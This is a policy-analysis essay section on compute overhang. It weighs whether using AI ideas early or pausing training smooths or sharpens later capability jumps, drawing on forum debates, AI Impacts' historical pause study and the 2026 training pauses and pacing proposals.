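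## Whether using an idea early makes later jumps smaller

Even if a head start washes out completely, it can change how suddenly capability rises. Companies keep installing chips while an idea goes unused, so the longer developers take to use it, the more hardware they can apply it to when they do. Some people conclude that a developer with a useful idea should use it at once, which would use up the compute overhang in small steps and make later jumps smaller.

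### When waiting makes the jump larger

Suppose a lab has two ideas today. The first multiplies effective compute by 3 at every size of training run. The second, the scale-dependent idea from the earlier example, breaks even at the size of today's largest run, and its gain grows by a factor of about 1.55 a year as the largest run triples.

| When the lab first uses the idea | Jump from the constant idea | Jump from the scale-dependent idea |
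|---|---|---|
| Today | 3x | None |
| After 1 year | 3x | 1.6x |
| After 2 years | 3x | 2.4x |
| After 3 years | 3x | 3.7x |
| After 4 years | 3x | 5.8x |

Using the constant idea early brings the first jump forward but doesn't change its size. At the ninefold yearly growth assumed earlier, the jump equals six months of ordinary progress whenever it happens.

Using the scale-dependent idea early does avoid a later jump. If the lab uses it from today, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year instead of ninefold, whereas if it waits three years, it gets about seven months of ordinary progress in a single training run.

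Constant gains can also produce a larger jump if a lab holds back several of them. Five ideas worth 1.2x each make five small steps if the lab uses them as they come, but one 2.5x jump if it saves them up. A rule that kept a whole field from using its ideas could therefore create a jump even if none of the ideas depended on scale, though one researcher withholding a single 1.2x idea could not.

The smoother path also brings dangerous levels of capability sooner. With the scale-dependent idea, the lab that starts today is 2.4 months ahead of the waiting path after one year and 7.2 months ahead after three, when the waiting path jumps and catches up. If a rival finds and uses the idea after a year, the world gets a 1.6x jump then, however long the first lab keeps waiting.

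### Altman and Christiano on using up the overhang

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI as a whole. He wrote that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and write regulation. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, meaning a slow climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. One reason was that an early AGI would probably mean a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

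Altman did not explain the phrase. One reader of *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum post about the essay, took him to mean that after a ten-year delay, hardware would be so good that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Another found the claim confusing, because if AGI came soon, companies could still spend much more on compute. That reader distinguished between labs working on AGI for ten years and finishing, and labs stopping for ten years and then building it almost immediately. In the first case, labs use new chips as they arrive, so little overhang builds up unless progress depends on one missing insight. Altman's sentence does not specify which kind of wait he meant.

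His argument also requires that AGI come early because labs make better use of existing chips. If it comes early because companies build more chips, a late idea has more hardware to work with. A commenter on the same post asked why someone worried about overhang would be raising money to manufacture AI chips, and Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* made a similar criticism. A later author comment under a forum copy, titled *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety*, noted that OpenAI had secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. These deals don't refute the argument, but they make it hard to believe that worry about overhang has guided OpenAI's decisions.

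In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano made the argument about one method, warning that avoiding RLHF would make later progress more abrupt. He also preferred that the training run for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society drastically, cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a $1 billion run would leave companies more room to scale up suddenly.

Christiano's preference depends on when safety work is most useful. He expected the great majority of this work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous. A month at that stage would then be worth much more than a month in 2018, so a delay that gained a month in 2018 but lost one later would be a bad trade. He thought these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF, but not all of them.

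Christiano also conceded that it would be wrong to dismiss his own effect on the speed of AI progress as unimportant. He guessed that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most, though not among the top 10. In the comments, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. By the end of the exchange, Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano still thought it reasonable to see the release as a really destructive decision.

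A commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it made no difference, good or bad. The reply, which appears to be Christiano's, was that "doing things sooner matters a lot" and that this is the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering. If so, it is harder to dismiss the harm by arguing that head starts wash out. The position is still consistent if an early start helps safety research much more than it speeds up AI as a whole, which is plausible when few people work on safety. But that is an empirical claim, which the essay supports mainly with judgement.

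The history of RLHF also shows that finding an idea early does not necessarily make later jumps smaller. By Christiano's account, his team had refined the method until it seemed ready for products before he left OpenAI at the start of 2021. ChatGPT surprised the public almost two years later. If the surprise came from a gap between what models could do and what people believed, as he argues, early research had not closed that gap, which closed when millions of people tried the product.

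Another commenter asked whether it would be better to avoid RLHF and also decide collectively not to rush forward. Christiano's argument assumes that people will eventually release whatever they hold back, and that the field will then be free to catch up.

### Whether the field would make up a delay

The smoothing argument thus depends on delays washing out. Holding an idea back leads to a large jump if capability soon returns to where it would have been, and a smaller one if some of the delay remains.

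*Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, examines this question for a policy that caps the compute used in training runs. He compares two simple models. In one, labs reach the capability they would have had without the cap as soon as it ends. In the other, they resume progress at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the cap. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

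The earlier equation for software progress gives a rough idea of what decides whether using an idea early makes later jumps smaller. Suppose all AI development stops for a year in which hardware and software would each have tripled, and β = 1.

| What keeps growing during the pause | Jump when the pause ends | Delay remaining a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 12 months |
| Hardware | 3x | 6 months |
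| Hardware and research capacity (staff, tools, experiments) | 3x, then software grows sevenfold in a year instead of threefold | 1.4 months |

In the last row, software is at 1 instead of 3 when the pause ends. The next year's research adds 6 with or without the pause, so software reaches 7 instead of 9. The field catches up quickly because it can still make the easy discoveries it missed. But this assumes it has as many researchers, tools and machines as it would have had without the pause.

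Stein-Perlman expects less than full catch-up after a pause, because a pause cuts off several things that help labs build the next model. Labs learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better if they had done one of 10^27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, skilled staff and data from users.

A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly. This could happen if a law expires, a court strikes it down or a foreign breakthrough frightens the government. If a cap on training compute rises gradually, labs use up the overhang in steps, so he recommends planning from the start how a cap will end. He expects that some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or limiting the spread of ideas, would not create this kind of overhang.

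The exception for ideas shouldn't cover a slowdown that comes from holding back a method developers could use immediately. As the first example showed, the jump from such a method can grow with hardware even if nobody caps training. The exception does apply to an idea that nobody has found, because there is nothing to release all at once.

One reader thought a cap on training compute could leave labs further ahead than having no cap. Labs that can buy more compute every year look for ideas that use it. With a fixed budget, they would look harder for efficient methods, some of which might also work at large scale. When the cap ended, labs would have both the new methods and the new hardware. Stein-Perlman doubted that looking for efficiency would be a better way to find scalable methods, and suspected labs were already trying it. Neither had data from a lab under such a cap. A second reader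 pointed out that a cap on training doesn't limit the chips that run models, so a dangerous model that escaped or leaked could still run in many places.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023, argues that nearly every input to AI progress would grow more slowly during a pause. Chip designers would invest less, factories would produce less and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the delayed work also has to happen in sequence, so a larger budget after the pause couldn't finish it all at once. The essay concedes that a sharp rise afterwards would be less surprising if a pause held back only one input while the rest grew normally.

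That concession applies to a withheld idea, because chip factories and other researchers keep working without it, but much less to a ban on AI development.

A commenter on the essay calculated how large the jump could be after a three-year pause. Three new generations of Nvidia cards would give 64 times as much compute per dollar, software would add another 64x, and growing budgets 8x, so the largest run would have about 32,000 times as much effective compute. This is 32-fold growth a year, almost the same as the 33-fold from combining Epoch AI's guess for software with the growth of the chip stock. The commenter therefore assumed that nothing slows down during the pause. At ninefold yearly growth, full catch-up after three years would be 729x, and if only hardware kept tripling, the jump would be 27x. Nvidia's gaming cards also came out about two years apart at the time, so three generations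 in three years is too many.

Another commenter thought that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs and leave about 90% of the overhang problem, because labs would still sell existing models, buy chips and improve algorithms on smaller runs. The 90% figure is a guess, but the argument seems right about demand for chips, since most of a lab's compute goes to work other than its largest training runs.

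Nearly three years passed between GPT-3 and the first run about 100 times larger, which suggests that companies use up a large budget overhang slowly. According to the essay on overhang risk, a pause leaves safety researchers with less time only if labs use up the overhang in months. But labs might move faster today because investors now expect larger models to pay off.

### What happened after other technologies stopped

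In the 2023 AI Impacts study that supplied the optical-cable example, Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had followed a clear trend, paused because of an outside event such as a war or a law, and then grown rapidly back to the old trend, driven by an input that had kept improving. He went through several hundred graphs from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, and found no good example.

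The closest case was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Apart from a small gain in 1947, it made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. The record still did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and another pause followed. Heninger notes that few people cared much about the record. Somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner if it had mattered more.

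The American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 could have been a test, because manufacturing improved a great deal during it, but Heninger found no comparable data on production costs before and after. People drank less after the ban than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost, though changed habits could also explain the drop in drinking.

He offers three explanations for the missing examples. First, governments rarely lift a ban completely. American scientists halted certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and after a conference the next year they replaced the ban with strict guidelines. Second, a ban discourages investors and students, and people who have changed careers may not return. Third, a ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Racing cars account for almost none of the market for jet engines, but AI accounts for a large part of the market for advanced chips,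 so a pause in AI would also slow hardware progress.

Heninger argues that advocates of nuclear power also don't expect a full catch-up. Some think looser rules could make reactors ten times cheaper to build, which would return costs to their 1960s level. A return to the extrapolated 1960s trend would require reactors a million times cheaper. Commenters replied that a nuclear industry could still grow faster than usual after deregulation as it adopted designs it already had. This would be overhang with only partial catch-up. AI Impacts received a similar objection about AI, where researchers have often broken records simply because new hardware let them try more algorithms.

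One reader suggested the treaties that limited warships between the world wars as a possible example of overhang. The American navy had about eight aircraft carriers at the start of the Second World War and, by the reader's weighted count, more than eight times as much carrier strength by 1945. Heninger checked and found an apparent overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The data also contained errors of up to a factor of ten. Another commenter argued that the war itself caused the expansion. Countries build warships when they expect to fight, so a surge in tonnage doesn't show that unused technology had accumulated.

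Very few of the several hundred graphs therefore test whether growth catches up after a halt, because most of the technologies were never halted from outside. The result is good evidence that a full rebound isn't the normal outcome, but it can't rule out a partial one.

It is also only indirect evidence about a withheld idea. Two of Heninger's explanations, the loss of investors and staff and the fall in demand for inputs, concern a ban on a whole technology. If one lab keeps one algorithm to itself, students still enter AI and factories still make chips. Heninger's first explanation doesn't apply either, because a lab doesn't need a legislature's permission to use its own idea. The land speed record is a closer comparison, because an existing invention became available to a field that had not been able to use it, and progress was rapid for a while.

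### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

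There seems to be no public measurement of whether either company caught up afterwards, and one would be hard to make. At about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, two weeks of progress is 0.6 points, far less than the usual difference between one model and the next. The companies also stopped only part of their work, so staff could prepare data, run experiments and improve algorithms in the meantime.

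*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a graph that OpenAI published later in the year as showing a remarkable acceleration in pre-training over the past year or so. That period includes the August pauses, but the graph doesn't settle the matter, because a faster trend could hide a short delay and the graph doesn't separate catch-up from other progress.

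The public argument about slowing AI has often focused on considerations other than compute overhang. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, which did not include compute overhang, were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

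Overhang still matters for many of the proposals because they are temporary. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Zvi quotes Dean Ball, who signed a public letter on pacing AI. Ball says that he and most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Such a slowdown would leave less to catch up on than a halt, but labs could still speed up suddenly when it ended.

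Some proposals keep the hardware running on other work. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) is a temporary pause in which companies must spend all their compute on running models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In its example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

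If such a cap ended overnight, the example company could multiply its capabilities compute by about 3.4 by moving the chips back, and by more if it had bought new ones. It might not have the ideas or staff to use the extra compute well at first. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to put a more durable policy in place. If they succeeded, the chips would not suddenly return to capabilities work.

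OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Hardware would keep accumulating under such a limit too. Labs could keep improving models in ways the limit doesn't cover, which would use up some of the overhang but weaken the slowdown.

Holding models back could also slow the labs that follow the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, copy efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, and pick up ideas from published research. If American labs delayed releases by six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months' worth of new models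 to learn from. If these estimates are right, a method that the leaders withhold may take longer to appear elsewhere, so hardware would have more time to grow before anyone used it.
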